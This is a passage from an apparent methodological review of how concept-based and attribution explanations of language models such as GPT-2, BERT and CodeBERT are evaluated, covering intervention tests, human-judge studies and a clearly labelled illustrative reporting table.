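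The conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than these numbers suggest. The methods explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this deliberately, to test the explanations against the language model. But a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose a word, so a perfect explanation of the probe could still fail their test. For example, a second probe was linear, so all three methods gave the same, exact explanation of it, yet the correlation with the size of the effect was only 0.26.

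The averaging method also explains part of the failure to predict direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the evaluation texts and its mean in 100 background texts. Both sets are random samples of the same dataset, so this difference is mostly chance and its sign is close to random. The average score can therefore hardly predict direction. Its correlation with direction was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the probe's raw weights. Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, but their correlation with direction was still only 0.09 to 0.14 across both probes.

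Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 200 sentences so that they knew the source of the change. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to 100 neutral sentences and deleted the only sentiment word from 100 others. A feature whose activation had changed ranked above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an addition, but only 52% of the time, almost chance, after a deletion. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If word attributions in encoders behave similarly, they will be better at identifying a word that influenced the prediction than at showing the effect of a missing word.

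The findings of Kamp and colleagues are compatible with this. A method is suspect if its results differ from those of all the others, but several methods can agree because they share a formula, a baseline or a target. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input both multiply gradients by the input, so their results are not independent evidence.

### What people found helpful

The studies with human judges measure plausibility. LACOAT did well by this standard. Four annotators looked at explanations for 50 predictions, and the majority found that the concept helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. It helped with 27 of the 28 correct predictions and 17 of the 22 wrong ones, and it never hindered their understanding. ChatGPT's written summaries were less successful, and the majority judged them accurate descriptions of the concept in only 22 of the 50 cases.

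The annotators already knew the prediction when they judged whether the concept explained it. If BERT predicts "positive" and the explanation shows five positive reviews, most people will see a connection. The study had no control for this, but one would be easy to add by showing annotators, for some predictions, the concept of a different review with the same predicted label. If the swapped concepts also helped in 40 of 50 cases, the review's own concept would have contributed little.

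Agreement between the annotators on the main question was only fair, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This may be an overestimate, because Yu and colleagues compared each annotator with the combined answer, which included that annotator's own vote.

In a second study, four annotators compared LACOAT with integrated gradients and Cockatiel, another concept-based method, on 100 predictions. They scored each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 3. LACOAT scored at least as high as both other methods in 89% of cases when the ratings were combined, and in 72% to 87% of cases for individual annotators. Because ties counted in LACOAT's favour, this figure would have been 52% even for an annotator who scored at random.

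The annotators saw LACOAT's explanations for layers 0, 6 and 12, but integrated gradients only for layer 0 and Cockatiel only for layer 12. Some of their preference for LACOAT may therefore reflect the extra information. Showing annotators LACOAT's layer-0 concept beside the layer-0 saliency scores would reveal what the concept adds to the salient word.

Participants in the word-cloud study by Garg and colleagues had a harder task, because they had to guess the model's prediction and each guess was either right or wrong. They were right more often with CLVQ-VAE than with LACOAT's clustering (78% against 54%) and more confident (8.4 out of 10 on average against 6.0).

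The 266 guesses are a smaller sample than they appear because they covered only 19 sentences, and with CLVQ-VAE the participants nearly always agreed (kappa 0.86). The result therefore depends mostly on those sentences, and the difference between 78% and 54% corresponds to about five of them.

Asking people to guess the model's prediction comes closer to testing faithfulness than asking them to rate an explanation, but a correct guess still doesn't show that the model used the concept. A word's concept can change with the label of the whole review, so a word cloud for an unimportant word might reveal the prediction just as well. Showing people the concept of a randomly chosen word from the same review would test this.

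Garg and colleagues' design experiments show that judging concepts by plausibility can lead to a different choice from measuring the effect of removing them. They compared three ways of choosing the starting concept vectors. Ordinary k-means gave the lowest probe accuracy after concept removal in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but four language models that judged the concepts preferred those from a version of k-means that groups vectors by direction instead of distance. Neither measure is a perfect guide, and the removal test can give a good score when labels are reversed.

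Sharma and colleagues' user study measured the contributions of the word and the concept separately. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to recognise programming languages and showed three researchers the code, the prediction, the most salient token, a word cloud of its concept and a written explanation. The token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases. The concept helped in 48.6%, including 37.0% in which the token alone was not enough. Either the token or the concept gave a satisfactory explanation in about 61% of cases. One sentence in their appendix could also mean that the 37.0% is a share of only the cases in which the token was not enough, which would reduce the concept's added contribution to 28% of all cases.

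This supports the claim that a concept can clarify an ambiguous token such as "<". But the researchers answered from their own knowledge of programming languages, so a word cloud full of PHP tags would have looked like a good explanation even if CodeBERT had recognised PHP by its indentation. Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on detecting compilation errors, where unstable attributions made it harder to apply.

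### What to report with an explanation

A user who publishes a concept explanation should name the layer, because the explanation concerns a word out of context at layer 0, a mixture of a word and its surroundings at layer 8, and the whole review at the last layer of a sentiment model. The user should also state the selection rule and which token it selected. If the rule selected the classification token, the saliency scores may not have affected the choice.

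The report also needs the result of an intervention that matches the claim. The table uses invented results to show what a report on the film review could contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | RoBERTa, layer 8 |
| Selection rule | Highest absolute integrated-gradient score, zero baseline, 500 steps |
| Selected token | "captures" |
| Concept | 96% of members come from positive reviews, against 35% of random tokens matching at this layer |
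| Claim about the word | Replacing "captures" with five neutral verbs lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.62 on average, while replacing "town" lowers it to 0.94 |
| Claim about the vector | Putting the layer-8 vector of a neutral verb at this position lowers the probability to 0.70 |
| Claim about the concept | Swapping the concept's mean for that of another positive concept lowers it to 0.93, and swapping it for that of a negative concept lowers it to 0.41 |

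These results would support choosing "captures" and show that the model used something positive in that word's vector. They would not justify a more specific description of the concept, such as "verbs of artistic success", because another positive concept worked almost as well. If replacing the vector had lowered the probability but replacing the word had not, the influence would have come from elsewhere in the sentence, and the explanation should not name "captures" as the source.
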